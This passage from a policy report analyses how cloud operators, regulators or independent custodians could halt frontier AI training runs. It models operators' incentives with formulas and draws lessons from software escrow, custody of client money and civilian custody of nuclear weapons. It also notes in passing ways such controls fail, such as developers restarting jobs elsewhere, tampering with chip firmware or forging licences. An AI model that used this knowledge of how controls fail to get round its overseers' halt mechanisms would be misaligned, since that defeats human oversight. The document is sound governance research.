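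CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, is even less able to absorb the cost of a halt. One customer supplied 30 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and another supplied 24 percent, according to *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026). *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company paid $846 million in net interest and lost $709 million in the same quarter. Losing its largest customer for a quarter would cost it about $1.1 billion in revenue, more than it paid in interest.

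CoreWeave's customers also in effect lend it money by paying in advance. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, found that these advances brought in more cash than its operations did, and that CoreWeave expected $9 billion in prepayments. If a halt kept customers from using machines they had paid for, they would presumably want their money back.

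Smaller companies can be even more exposed. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, calculated that AI developers' commitments to Nscale, a young British data center company, came to 3,133 times Nscale's revenue for a year. The same newsletter says CoreWeave's shares fell 8 percent and Oracle's fell 6 percent on October 8, when the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was near $50 billion rather than the $70 billion that some had assumed. If a story about how OpenAI counts its revenue could cause those falls, a halt of OpenAI's main training run would probably cause much larger ones.

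Replacing a frontier developer is also hard, because there are so few. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts signed contracts for AI computing at face value, including some sums that are only upper limits. OpenAI accounts for $730 billion of the total and Anthropic for $672 billion. Microsoft, the next largest buyer, accounts for $71 billion.

The current shortage of computers weakens this argument a little. Anthropic pays extra for machines it can get quickly, so an operator that evicted OpenAI in late 2026 might find a new tenant within weeks, though it would still have to explain the eviction to that tenant.

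### Who runs the data centers outside the United States?

All of these companies are American except Nscale, and American operators also run a large share of the data centers abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues measured this share in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2026) because a government that can't send inspectors into a foreign data center may still be able to give orders to the company that runs it. They collected public information on 775 built or planned data center projects, worth about $360 billion in total, in 123 countries other than the United States. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there.

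| Operator's home | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of value, AI projects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| The host country (other than China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Another foreign country | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects made up nearly half of the total value. Private owners, public owners and public-private partnerships each had a similar number of projects. Nearly all the supercomputers were at least partly publicly owned, while most of the ordinary data centers were private. Public owners don't depend on a developer's rent the way CoreWeave does, but a government that has paid for a national AI project may be just as reluctant to stop it.

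Richardson and colleagues combined their result with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is inside the United States. American law applies there directly, and may reach 48 percent of the remainder through the operators:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The United States could therefore have some legal claim over about 76 percent of the world's compute, or 80 percent if the calculation uses the share for AI projects. Richardson and colleagues think operators may be America's second most far-reaching tool for influencing AI development abroad, after export controls on chips. Unlike export controls, operators can act on chips that have already left the country.

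These percentages are rough. The researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing power, had little information about China, and could not identify the operators of projects that make up more than a third of the total value. They also stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, so the figures leave out Oracle's later contract with OpenAI, which is worth nearly as much as all 775 projects together.

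A legal claim is also weaker than control. Richardson and colleagues point out that several governments can claim authority over one data center, and that enforcement depends on the operator's cooperation and agreements between countries. They expect the United States would have to negotiate with the host governments. An American operator is not necessarily independent, either. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle were among the companies that appeared most often in the study, so a government that relied on American operators would mostly be relying on the investors, competitors and landlords described above.

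### When would an operator halt a run?

Suppose an operator receives a warning that its customer's model is dangerous, and it has to decide whether to act. A simple model of its choice needs four quantities:

- p, the chance that the warning is right;
- H, the harm that a halt would avert if the warning is right;
- s, the share of that harm the operator would otherwise have to pay for;
- C, the operator's own cost if it halts and the warning turns out to be false.

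An operator that cares only about money halts when

p × s × H > (1 − p) × C

The left side is the expected bill that it avoids by halting. The right side is the expected cost of halting for nothing. Rearranged, the rule gives the certainty that the operator needs before it acts:

p > C ÷ (C + s × H)

If C is $400 million, H is $10 billion and s is 1 percent, the operator would have to pay for only $100 million of the harm, so it would wait to halt until it was 80 percent certain (400 ÷ 500). If it had to pay for all the harm, it would halt at about 4 percent. The three inputs are illustrative and unmeasured, though $400 million is about ten days' rent under the first terms of SpaceX's lease to Anthropic.

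| Illustrative case | C | s × H | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $400 million | $100 million | 80% |
| The operator pays for all the harm | $400 million | $10 billion | About 4% |
| Legal protection reduces the cost of a false alarm | $20 million | $100 million | About 17% |
| Half the time, the developer just resumes elsewhere | $400 million | $50 million | About 89% |

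An operator looking at power readings and bills will rarely be 80 percent certain about a model's intentions or abilities. If it needed that much certainty before ordering a halt, it would wait until the harm had started.

A low value of s is plausible because victims would probably sue the developer first, or whoever had misused the model, and the operator would reply that it only supplied machines. Even if the operator lost in court, it couldn't pay more than it had. If a disaster cost $1 trillion and the operator could pay $10 billion before it went bankrupt, s could not be more than 1 percent.

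The formula also overstates the operator's incentive to halt, because it assumes that a justified halt costs the operator nothing. The operator may lose rent whether or not the warning was right. If L is the rent lost in a justified halt, the left side becomes p × (s × H − L). With s × H at $100 million, an operator that would lose more than $100 million in rent would never halt, even if it were certain the warning was right. SpaceX's lease will soon bring in about $100 million a day.

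Owning part of the developer can make an operator either more or less willing to halt. Suppose the law made Anthropic pay for the full $10 billion. Amazon, with 14.7 percent of the company, would bear about $1.47 billion of the loss through its shares, and with C at $400 million it would halt at 21 percent certainty instead of 80 percent. But if a needless halt lowered Anthropic's value by 1 percent, Amazon would lose about another $1.4 billion, and the certainty it needed would rise to about 55 percent. An operator that owns shares can therefore be a better safeguard than one that only rents out computers, but only if developers have to pay for the harm they cause, because otherwise the shares only give it a reason to let training continue.

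Companies don't care only about money. An operator's managers might stop a model because it frightened them, because employees threatened to resign, or to protect the company's reputation, which mattered when Microsoft restricted the Israeli military unit. These motives have the same effect as a higher s in the formula. But they are hard to predict, and a safety plan that relies on an operator's conscience has much the same weakness as one that relies on the developer's.

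### Changing the operator's incentives

The cheapest remedy is to protect an operator from lawsuits if it halts a run in good faith. In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act already protects companies that remove online material they consider objectionable, but it doesn't clearly cover switching off a training run. Similar protection for halts could remove the largest item in C, the damages a developer might win.

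It might not bring C down to the $20 million in the table, though. A law can stop OpenAI from suing Oracle but can't make OpenAI renew its contract. The law would also have to override some contract terms. Anthropic's minimum-spending deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft let it leave if the supplier commits a material breach and doesn't fix it, according to AIStockWire. A halt that a court considered unjustified might be such a breach, and Anthropic could then cancel tens of billions of dollars in promised spending.

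An indemnity goes further than legal protection, because a government, insurance fund or other party repays the operator for what it loses by halting. This would help CoreWeave more, since it is probably more worried about paying next month's interest than about a lawsuit. But an operator that loses nothing by halting may do so on any rumour. To discourage this, the indemnity could leave the operator to pay the first few million dollars itself, or apply only if the operator had followed an agreed procedure.

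Penalties for inaction work on the other side of the formula. If an operator that ignored a correct warning would certainly have to pay a fine F, it would halt when

p × (s × H + F) > (1 − p) × C

To make the operator act at 10 percent certainty, the fine would have to be $3.5 billion if C is $400 million, but only $80 million if legal protection has already reduced C to $20 million. Combining legal protection with penalties is therefore far easier than relying on penalties alone. The fine would have to be twice as large if the operator had only an even chance of getting caught. The AI Kill Switch Act's maximum fine for a developer that defies an emergency order is $20 million a day, about an eighth of the average daily payment to Oracle under its contract with OpenAI.

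Fining operators for ignoring warnings also gives them a reason not to monitor, because they can't ignore a warning they never received. The law would have to require some minimum of monitoring as well, which brings back the constitutional problems with government-ordered searches.

The last remedy is to pay the operator the same fee whether or not the machines run. Large contracts already do this in part. Customer commitments made up 98 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter, and much of Anthropic's cloud spending is also fixed. But these terms protect the operator only when the customer chooses not to use the machines. An operator that turns them off has stopped supplying what the customer is paying for, so the contract would need to state that the fee continues during a halt that meets agreed conditions.

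The developer would then pay for idle machines, which seems fair if its model was dangerous but not if the alarm was false. The developer and operator could agree that the operator will refund some or all of the fee if an outside reviewer finds that the halt was unjustified.

Even with a fixed fee, an operator needs the developer to renew its contract. Developers choose their operators, and a developer that dislikes interruptions will choose an operator that has never caused any. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, so an operator known for halting runs could lose a lot of business to its competitors. An operator that accepted stricter terms alone would be at a disadvantage. Applying the same terms to every operator would remove that disadvantage, but would probably require a law.

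### A halt for the wrong reasons

It is possible to make operators too willing. The operator's own cost is only part of what a false alarm costs, because the developer loses time and its customers may lose a service. Suppose the total is $1 billion. Someone who counted everybody's losses would then halt at

$1 billion ÷ ($1 billion + $10 billion) ≈ 9 percent

An operator with C at $20 million and s at 10 percent would halt at about 2 percent, which is much too readily. Remedies that each look sensible alone can together make an operator too quick to halt, and nobody knows the real values well enough to set them precisely.

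Rivalry makes overshooting more likely. Let R be what an operator gains when a competitor's model arrives late. It gains this whether or not the warning was right, so it halts when

p × s × H + R > (1 − p) × C

If R is larger than C, the operator has a reason to halt training even without evidence of danger. A month's delay to a leading model could easily be worth more than $400 million to a competitor. The threat of damages and the loss of rent discourage Google and SpaceX from trying this. Legal protection that reduced C to $20 million would remove most of that deterrent, so a remedy that suits Oracle could be dangerous if it also covered SpaceX. A law could deny the protection to operators that build competing models, or grant it only after an outside evaluator had confirmed the danger. A pause of an hour or two while the evaluator checked would do little damage.

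Governments could also cause bad halts. An American operator needs export licences, building permits and often government contracts, so an official can put pressure on it without issuing a formal order. In 2024, the Supreme Court let the National Rifle Association sue a New York official who had allegedly pressed insurers to drop the group because of its advocacy. A developer could try a similar claim if officials had used an operator to punish the developer for its public statements, but it would struggle to prove this if everyone involved said the reason was safety.

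The reach that Richardson and colleagues describe would also make foreign customers nervous. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off service to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner about 49 percent owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned it. India's government had no part in the decision. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service about a week later. Countries that expect such treatment have a reason to build data centers with local operators, which would also put more of the world's compute beyond the reach of a justified halt.

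A government could also prevent a halt by pressing an operator to keep the machines running, either to stay ahead of a foreign rival or because its army uses the model. Investors notice the political risk too. Four days after the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) described the government's ability to shut Anthropic down as a problem for its share sale. As shareholders, Amazon and Google would have had the same worry.

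## What do escrow and custody in software, finance and nuclear weapons show?

Most of the companies that could switch off a frontier model today earn money from it. People in other fields have handled similar conflicts of interest by leaving a valuable asset with a third party. In each of the three arrangements in the table, the party that wants to use the asset doesn't fully control it.

| Arrangement | What the custodian holds | Who can release it | Who pays |
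|---|---|---|---|
| Software escrow | A copy of a program's source code | The escrow agent, once an agreed event has happened | The customer or the supplier |
| Custody of client money in the US | Cash and securities | The custodian, on instructions from the client or adviser | Usually the client |
| Civilian custody of US nuclear weapons, 1947–1967 | Bombs, or their nuclear parts | The president | Taxpayers |

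### Software escrow

A business that licenses a program normally gets a version that computers can run but engineers can't easily change. The supplier keeps the source code, the version its programmers write and edit. If the supplier goes bankrupt, nobody else can fix the program's faults. Under an escrow contract, the supplier leaves a copy of the source code with a neutral company, which gives it to the customer if the supplier fails.

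The contract is between the customer, the supplier and the escrow agent. Escode's *Software Escrow Agreements*, a page from a company that sells the service, explains that the supplier periodically deposits new copies of the code. The contract also lists the events that oblige the agent to release it. Escode's *Software Escrow Clause* gives insolvency, the end of support and failure to maintain the software as typical events. VITA's *Source code escrow*, part of Virginia's purchasing manual, also suggests release if the supplier fails to perform any obligation under the agreement.

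The escrow agent has little to decide. In Virginia, the supplier and the state agency negotiate the release terms, and the agent applies them. If a supplier disputes a release, the agent usually keeps the code until an arbitrator or court rules. Its fee is modest and doesn't depend on how well the software sells. It may still want to please suppliers, since in Virginia they choose the agent.

A release doesn't end the customer's payments. Section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a customer keep using licensed software after a bankrupt supplier abandons the contract, but the customer must keep paying the licence fees. Morgan Lewis' *Contract Corner Source Code Escrow Part 2* (2014) advises customers to list maintenance and support fees separately, because otherwise they may have to keep paying for support that nobody provides. A contract that allowed a halt would similarly need to specify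 who pays for idle machines.

Nobody seems to publish figures on how often code released from escrow is usable, and releases are rare and usually private. The nearest evidence comes from tests of deposits. Iron Mountain, once one of the largest escrow agents, gave the widely quoted figure that 97.4 percent of the deposits it had analysed were incomplete. It also said that 74 percent needed more input from the developer before engineers could turn the code into a working program. These figures could exaggerate the problem, because Iron Mountain sold the tests and customers may have ordered them mainly for deposits they already doubted, but they still give little reason to trust an untested deposit.

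EscrowTech's *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* describes one common gap. If part of a program, such as a spell checker, came from another company, the supplier may not have its source code or the right to deposit it. SCL's *Investing in business continuity*, an article for technology lawyers, attributes inadequate arrangements partly to customers' mistaken belief that escrow agreements come with rigid standard terms.

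An agent can catch many of these problems by building the program from the deposited files and checking that it runs. Escrow London's *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template*, a contract for software that runs in the cloud, provides for verification tests on the supplier's deposits.

Testing is the part of escrow that applies best to halting AI training. An operator might have a contractual right to suspend a developer and employ a technician who knows which breaker to open. When it tries to halt a run, it could still discover that the same breaker feeds another customer, or that the developer's software restarts the job on spare machines. The surest way to find such problems beforehand is to stop a real run for a few minutes.

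Release events apply less well to AI training. A bankruptcy filing is public and the supplier can hardly deny it, but a developer would almost certainly contest a judgement that its half-trained model is dangerous. If the custodian had to wait for an arbitrator, a 90-day training run could finish before the ruling. A missed safety test would be easier to prove than a dangerous model.

Deposits would also need to be more frequent. Escode mentions monthly or quarterly deposits, which may be enough for an accounting program. But a 90-day training run could start and finish between quarterly deposits, so a custodian would have to receive each checkpoint as the cluster saved it.

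Escrow is also meant to keep software running, which is nearly the opposite of a halt. By the time the agent releases the code, the supplier has often gone out of business and has little left to protect. A developer facing a halt would be a paying customer with a valuable project and good lawyers. The popularity of escrow is therefore weak evidence that developers would accept a custodian with power over their machines.

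### Client money and the Madoff fraud

An investment adviser decides what to buy and sell with a client's money. If the adviser also holds the money, the client must rely on the adviser's own reports that it is still there. Bernard Madoff exploited this for decades. His New York firm held clients' money and produced their account statements. It claimed to invest the money but kept it in a bank account and paid departing clients with deposits from new ones. When the fraud collapsed in December 2008, the statements showed about $65 billion. Less than a third of that was deposits that clients had lost, and the rest was fictitious profit.

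If an independent custodian had held the assets, clients could have compared its statements with Madoff's. Some funds that invested with Madoff named a bank, such as HSBC, as custodian, but the bank then appointed Madoff's own firm to hold the assets, so he still controlled them.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, also missed a simple check. Its staff never obtained the Depository Trust Company's central records of who holds American shares. The SEC's inspector general later reported that in early 2005, those records showed Madoff's firm holding less than $18 million of certain large companies' shares, while one client fund alone supposedly owned about $2.5 billion of them.

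The SEC already had a custody rule, but most advisers could avoid surprise examinations. Reinhart's *SEC Amends Custody Rules for Registered Investment Advisers* notes that the agency cited Madoff when it proposed a stricter version. The SEC (2009) published that proposal in May 2009, and the final rule took effect in March 2010. It works roughly as follows:

1. The adviser keeps clients' cash and securities with a "qualified custodian", usually a bank or a broker.
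2. The custodian sends account statements directly to the clients. If the adviser sends its own statements as well, it has to urge clients to compare the two, according to the SEC's *Rule 206(4)-2 Supporting Statement*.
3. Once a year, an independent accountant arrives without warning and verifies the assets.
4. If the accountant finds a material discrepancy, it has one business day to notify the SEC, as Snell & Wilmer's *Surprise! SEC Approves Amendments to the Custody Rule* (2010) explains.

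The rule allows advisers to hold client assets themselves or through a related company, but those that do generally need an additional report on their internal controls from an accountant whose work a national oversight board regularly inspects. This requirement addresses another weakness in the Madoff case, where the auditor was a firm with only one active accountant, who later pleaded guilty to fraud.

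National Law Review's *SEC Adopts Madoff Inspired Custody Rules Investment Advisers* explains that an adviser doesn't need a surprise examination if it has "custody" only because it deducts its fees from clients' accounts. Investment funds can also avoid the examination by sending audited accounts to their investors every year.

It is hard to say how much fraud the rule has prevented, because frauds that were never attempted leave no record. The rule has probably cost the industry little. PLANADVISER's *SEC Tightens Adviser Custody Rules* reports that, as the SEC observed, most advisers already kept client assets with a third party. Clients usually pay the custodian, whose fees are small relative to the assets it holds, and the adviser hires the accountant.

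Finance is the most encouraging of the three precedents in one respect, because an adviser can keep trading assets while a bank holds them. Similarly, a developer can keep training models on machines that an operator controls, as OpenAI already does at Oracle's sites.

A custodian bank confirms that assets exist and carries out valid instructions, but it doesn't judge whether a trade is wise. A similar custodian of compute could check a developer's statement that it had paused a training run, or that it had used no more than an agreed number of accelerators, but it couldn't tell whether the model was dangerous. Such checks would work best if the custodian sent its records straight to a regulator, as a bank sends its statements straight to the client. If the developer passed the records on, it could falsify them first, as Madoff did with his statements.

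Surprise visits would have to be more frequent. If an inspector makes one visit a year, on a random day, the chance that it falls within a particular 90-day training run is

90 ÷ 365 ≈ 25 percent

With eight visits on independently chosen days, the chance that at least one falls within the run is

1 − (275 ÷ 365)⁸ ≈ 90 percent

An accountant needs only one visit because the client's money should be there every day of the year. An inspector of data centers would need fewer visits if they also examined past records of power and machine use, provided the developer couldn't edit those records.

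HSBC's role is also a warning for AI. A law that only named a colocation landlord as custodian would add little, because the developer would still run the machines. The custodian would need its own meters and staff to operate the switches.

### Civilian custody of nuclear weapons

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of American nuclear weapons to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The army had run the wartime bomb project, and many scientists and politicians didn't want it to keep control of the weapons. The AEC's five civilian commissioners were responsible for developing, making and keeping them, and only the president could order the commissioners to hand any over. The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) recounts this history in *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a formerly secret study that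 is still partly redacted.

The AEC had its own budget from Congress, so it didn't depend on the military for money. However, it also built the bombs, so the Act separated the weapons from their users but not from their maker. A custodian of AI training computers would have to be independent of the model developer.

The military soon asked for custody of the bombs. In a June 1948 memorandum, it argued that the people who would use a weapon had to be completely familiar with it, and that dividing responsibility between two authorities could lead to a failure to act. The AEC's scientists replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain, and that inspecting them helped the designers improve them. David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, put more weight on politics. He thought the bomb had such wide diplomatic consequences that the president shouldn't treat it as just another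 weapon.

Both sides put their case to President Harry Truman in a 15-minute meeting on July 21, 1948. Truman said that the responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he proposed to keep it, according to a declassified record, the National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948). Lilienthal's own notes, the National Security Archive's *Meeting with the President* (1948), record Army Secretary Kenneth Royall's complaint that 98 percent of the atomic energy money was going to weapons, which made no sense "if we aren't going to use them". Lilienthal doubted that this would reassure a president who was wondering whether to trust the military with the bomb.

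Truman refused the transfer. Three days after the meeting, he included custody of the weapons among "the proper functions of the civil authorities" in a statement (Truman Library, 1948). According to the defence secretary, James Forrestal, Truman said privately that he might reconsider after the autumn elections.

The refusal probably made little difference at first, because the military couldn't have used the bombs quickly anyway. Wainstein's declassified study, *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, reports that the head of Strategic Air Command expected a delay of up to five days before a single loaded bomber could take off. An attack by a full bomber group might take 30 days to prepare. Only two teams were available to assemble bombs, and each needed 24 to 36 hours per bomb. The AEC could have handed the bombs over in that time. But the military was slow partly because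 of civilian secrecy, which meant that few officers knew enough about the weapons to plan for their use.

Civilian control was also weaker in practice than in law. At one storage site around 1950, 11 AEC employees worked with about 500 military personnel, who guarded, inspected and maintained the bombs. The AEC didn't have enough staff to do this work itself and had no plan to hire more.

### How the demand for readiness ended separate custody

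Early American bombs came in two parts. A large assembly contained the explosives and electronics, and a small removable capsule contained the nuclear material. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could therefore let the military take the assemblies overseas while it kept the capsules at home. Presidents gave up this separation in stages.

| Date | What the president approved | What the AEC still held |
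|---|---|---|
| Mid-1950 | Assemblies without capsules for Britain, Guam and aircraft carriers | All the capsules |
| April 1951 | A small number of capsules for the Air Force, which took them to Guam | Nearly all the capsules |
| June 1953 | Capsules to match the assemblies at overseas sites where the US needed no other country's consent | Most of the stockpile |
| August 1955 | Military custody of dispersed weapons up to 600 kilotons | The reserve, and larger bombs even on military bases and ships |
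| February 1957 | Military officers as the AEC's custodians wherever the larger bombs were dispersed | The same weapons, with the larger bombs now only nominally in its custody |
| February 1959 | Military custody of all dispersed weapons | A reserve of about 18 percent of the stockpile |
| February 1967 | Military custody of the rest | No finished weapons |

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in 1949, and the Korean War began the next year. American commanders wanted weapons near the aircraft that would carry them. *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, a White House memo, reports that Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, thought the 1951 transfer ended the AEC's "civilian responsibility" for part of the wartime stockpile. One member of the AEC was already calling its custody "an empty concept".

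The stockpile then grew from about 1,000 bombs when Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953 to some 18,000 when he left office in 1961, according to *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2012). In 1953, the AEC held all but a few dozen of the bombs. A small civilian agency could look after a few storage sites in the United States, but it couldn't easily post its own people wherever the military kept a bomb.

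Civilian custody was awkward in practice. Under Eisenhower's 1955 compromise, the AEC kept custody of the most powerful bombs, those above 600 kilotons (about 40 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb), and had to send civilian custodians to bomber bases and ships. The defence secretary, Charles Wilson, complained that a civilian aboard a ship could reveal to an enemy what it was carrying, however well the navy disguised him. Crews also had to install the capsules before loading these bombs onto an aircraft. If a bomber fled its base in an emergency carrying a bomb without its capsule, it had to land again to get one before it could attack.

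The eventual solution was to make the local military commander the AEC's custodian. This satisfied the legal requirement, but the officer who held the bomb for the AEC also commanded the forces that would use it, so custody no longer served its purpose of keeping the bomb from its users.

The AEC also gave up its discretion in a crisis. After a practice alert in June 1955 revealed serious delays, the two sides agreed that its custodians would hand over their remaining weapons automatically if a senior commander declared a defence emergency. A revised agreement in 1960 moved that decision from individual commanders to the Joint Chiefs of Staff or a higher authority. The custodians would release the weapons when they received a written order with the right code word, and had no authority to judge whether the emergency was real.

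According to the Pentagon history, a main reason for the final transfer was that the time for operational decisions had shrunk from hours to minutes. By then nuclear warheads sat on missiles in silos and submarines, where a separate custodian could only have slowed a launch. The AEC itself proposed giving up its last weapons in 1966, when it held only about 6 percent of the stockpile at sites the military ran. The change would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year.

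The AEC did once use its custody to delay a president's order. On January 16, 1961, four days before he left office, Eisenhower ordered the transfer of more weapons to the military. In February the AEC told the new president, John F. Kennedy, that it would delay the transfer so he could review the order. It worried about sending more weapons abroad and about the erosion of civilian control. The Joint Chiefs protested. In May, Kennedy approved most of the plan but not the additional weapons for allied forces. The Pentagon history says the delay mattered little to most deployments, partly because production was behind schedule, but that officials considered its effect on plans for all-out nuclear war critical.

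This episode is the best evidence in the nuclear record for separate custody. The AEC only had to withhold the weapons until the president had looked at the question, without proving that the transfer was dangerous or overruling him. A custodian of AI training computers could similarly pause a run until someone with more authority had reviewed it.

The rest of the record is less encouraging, but it doesn't show that separate custody was useless. The military accepted that only the president could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, whoever held them. The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* notes that Truman had reserved this decision for himself after the atomic bombings of Japan. No American commander has used a nuclear weapon without permission, either during civilian custody or since, so it is hard to say how much safety the AEC's custody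 added.

An AI custodian would face some of the same pressures as the AEC. Developers would argue that a rival company or China might get ahead while their machines stood idle, much as generals warned about a Soviet attack. The developer's engineers would also do most of the daily work, because they understand the software, and a small independent staff could end up as outnumbered as the 11 AEC employees among 500 soldiers. If each exception to the custodian's control looked reasonable on its own, the custodian could lose control in practice without anyone deciding to take it away.

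### Coded locks

By 1960, some allied aircraft in Europe carried American nuclear weapons and had to be ready to take off within 15 minutes. The United States claimed it still had custody because anyone taking a weapon without permission would have to use force. A congressional subcommittee toured the bases late that year and doubted that this was enough to comply with the law. It recommended the permissive action link, a lock that makes a weapon unusable without a code.

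New weapon designs had made such a lock more valuable. In "sealed-pit" weapons, the nuclear material was a permanent part of the bomb, so a custodian could no longer keep it in a separate building. With a lock, the military could keep the complete weapon ready while someone else held the code needed to use it.

Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons under NATO commands in June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). An attached note by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible purposes, from the easiest to the hardest:

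- stopping a mentally disturbed individual;
- meeting legal and political requirements for American control;
- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or battle;
- making weapons useless to a group or foreign power that seized them.

Wiesner thought the available equipment would help a great deal with the first aim and would deter unauthorised use by troops. It couldn't fully achieve the last aim, because someone with enough time might bypass the lock. Preventing that would take a weapon that destroyed itself if anyone tampered with it. Engineers later built locks that disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

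The programme would cost $23.4 million and take until August 1964. Wiesner explained that any level of command could hold the code. Keeping it at a distant headquarters would give tighter control but require reliable communications. In an emergency, the headquarters could release the code to the American officer beside the weapon, which would restore both the earlier readiness and the earlier risks.

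The locks spread slowly. In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical ones. Users could also undermine a lock. According to AMU Edge, Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had once set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to save time in a war. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the lock gave almost no protection because the people it was meant to restrain had chosen the code.

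A lock of this kind is most attractive where an AI developer owns its site and nobody else can reach the breakers. Nitzberg's suggestion of chips that stop unless they keep receiving a message works on the same principle. The chips could stay in the developer's building while an outsider decided whether to keep sending the message. But Barnett and colleagues rate controls inside chips as far from ready. An AI developer would also have physical access to the hardware for years, whereas a soldier who wanted to misuse a bomb might have only minutes or hours to defeat the lock.

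### Training compute is never at rest

Source code in escrow and bombs in storage mostly sit untouched. The AEC could keep a bomb in a bunker for a year in peacetime without depriving the military of anything it was using. A developer uses its training machines every hour. At a pace of about one training step per second, a 90-day run involves

90 × 24 × 60 × 60 ≈ 7.8 million steps

and nobody could examine and approve each one. The custodian has to let the machines run most of the time and interrupt them only when something seems wrong.

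As a result, when an escrow agent or the AEC couldn't decide what to do, the code or the bomb stayed locked up, but a training run continues while the custodian of compute hesitates. Delay was easy for the AEC in 1961 because it only had to leave the weapons where they were. A custodian of compute would have to take machines away from people in the middle of their work to stop a run.

Client money is the closest match to AI training computers, since advisers use it constantly while a bank holds it. A bank can freeze an account when a court orders it, and the assets are still there when the freeze ends, though their price may have changed. Similarly, a developer with a recent checkpoint loses mainly time when a training run is stopped.

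Restoring access quickly matters less for training than it did for nuclear weapons. The military feared that a delay of minutes could let an enemy destroy its bombers and missiles on the ground, whereas a training run that restarts an hour late finishes about an hour late. A developer may have good commercial reasons to object to a pause of several weeks, but it can hardly claim to need its machines back within minutes. A hospital that relies on a deployed model may well need it back that fast, so a custodian would have to be more careful about cutting off models already in use.

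## What arrangement would make an independent halt credible?

Exceptions could gradually weaken an arrangement for halting AI training, as they weakened civilian custody of nuclear weapons. To prevent this, the arrangement would have to specify in advance who raises the alarm, who decides whether to halt, who stops the computers and who prevents training from restarting elsewhere. The four designs in the table divide these jobs differently.

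| | Operator's contractual right | Legal duty on operators | Independent custodian | Chips that need several parties' approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the danger | Operator, mostly from power and billing records | Regulator, from reports and tests | Custodian, from sealed tests, its own meters and people with a right to raise the alarm | The chip, but only for simple rules such as a limit on operations |
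| Deciding | Operator | Regulator | A panel, using triggers that all three parties have signed | The parties that hold the keys |
| Stopping | Operator | Operator, on the regulator's order | Operator or custodian | The chip blocks itself |
| Preventing a restart | Only at that operator's sites | At every operator under the law | Custodian keeps the checkpoints and warns other operators | On every chip with the mechanism |
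| Still missing | Clearer contract clauses | A statute and a regulator with technical staff | The organisation, its switches and its storage | The chips |

### A right in the contract or a duty in law

A contractual right would be the quickest to set up. The developer and the operator could agree that the operator may suspend a run immediately if it fails a safety test, and that the developer keeps paying during the suspension. But the two companies could also agree to waive the clause, and both would save money by doing so when a test failed. Nobody else would have a right to object, and the public might never find out.

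A legal duty takes that choice away from them. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024) is one such plan, an ambitious one to protect the world from superintelligent AI for at least 20 years. As Barnett and colleagues summarise it, the plan would require developers to obtain licences based on compute thresholds and justify the safety of their systems, and it would ban AI that improves itself. In an emergency, the authorities could call on the operator or the developer to shut a model down.

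One reader of the plan's announcement objected that a shutdown would be "costly and painful" for these companies, so they might be slow to act. The reader suggested giving the regulator the switch and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly. In a later edit, the reader added that this might already be the intention, with companies carrying out shutdowns only until chips had controls of their own.

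A regulator loses no rent in a halt, so it lacks that financial reason to keep a training run going. But a developer's right to sue is a fairly weak check on the regulator, because taxpayers would pay the damages and the developer might win its case years after a rival had overtaken it. It would be safer if the regulator gave the order and someone at the site who earns nothing from the run carried it out.

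British MPs have proposed a narrower duty. According to Okoone's *MPs propose establishing a legal “kill switch” for rogue AI systems*, data centers would have to install equipment for government shutdowns and test it in regular exercises. After a shutdown, the operator would have to analyse the incident and show that it had proper safeguards before restarting. These restart conditions are useful because many proposals barely cover restarting, but the government would still need a way to learn that a model was dangerous.

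### Chips that run only with permission

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a plan that includes building limits into accelerators. The development times in the table are the paper's estimates from 2025.

| Mechanism | What it would do | Development time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing through firmware | Stops or slows a chip that has used up its licensed operations | Within a year | Skilled users could tamper with the firmware or forge a licence |
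| Fixed sets | Limit how many chips can exchange data quickly | Less than a year | Training methods that need less communication |
| Model locking | Encrypts the weights so that only approved chips can run the model | 1 to 5 years | The developer can still misuse the model internally |
| Sealed supervising processors | Enforce many kinds of rules, including a cap on operations | Several years | Need new chips or additions to old ones |

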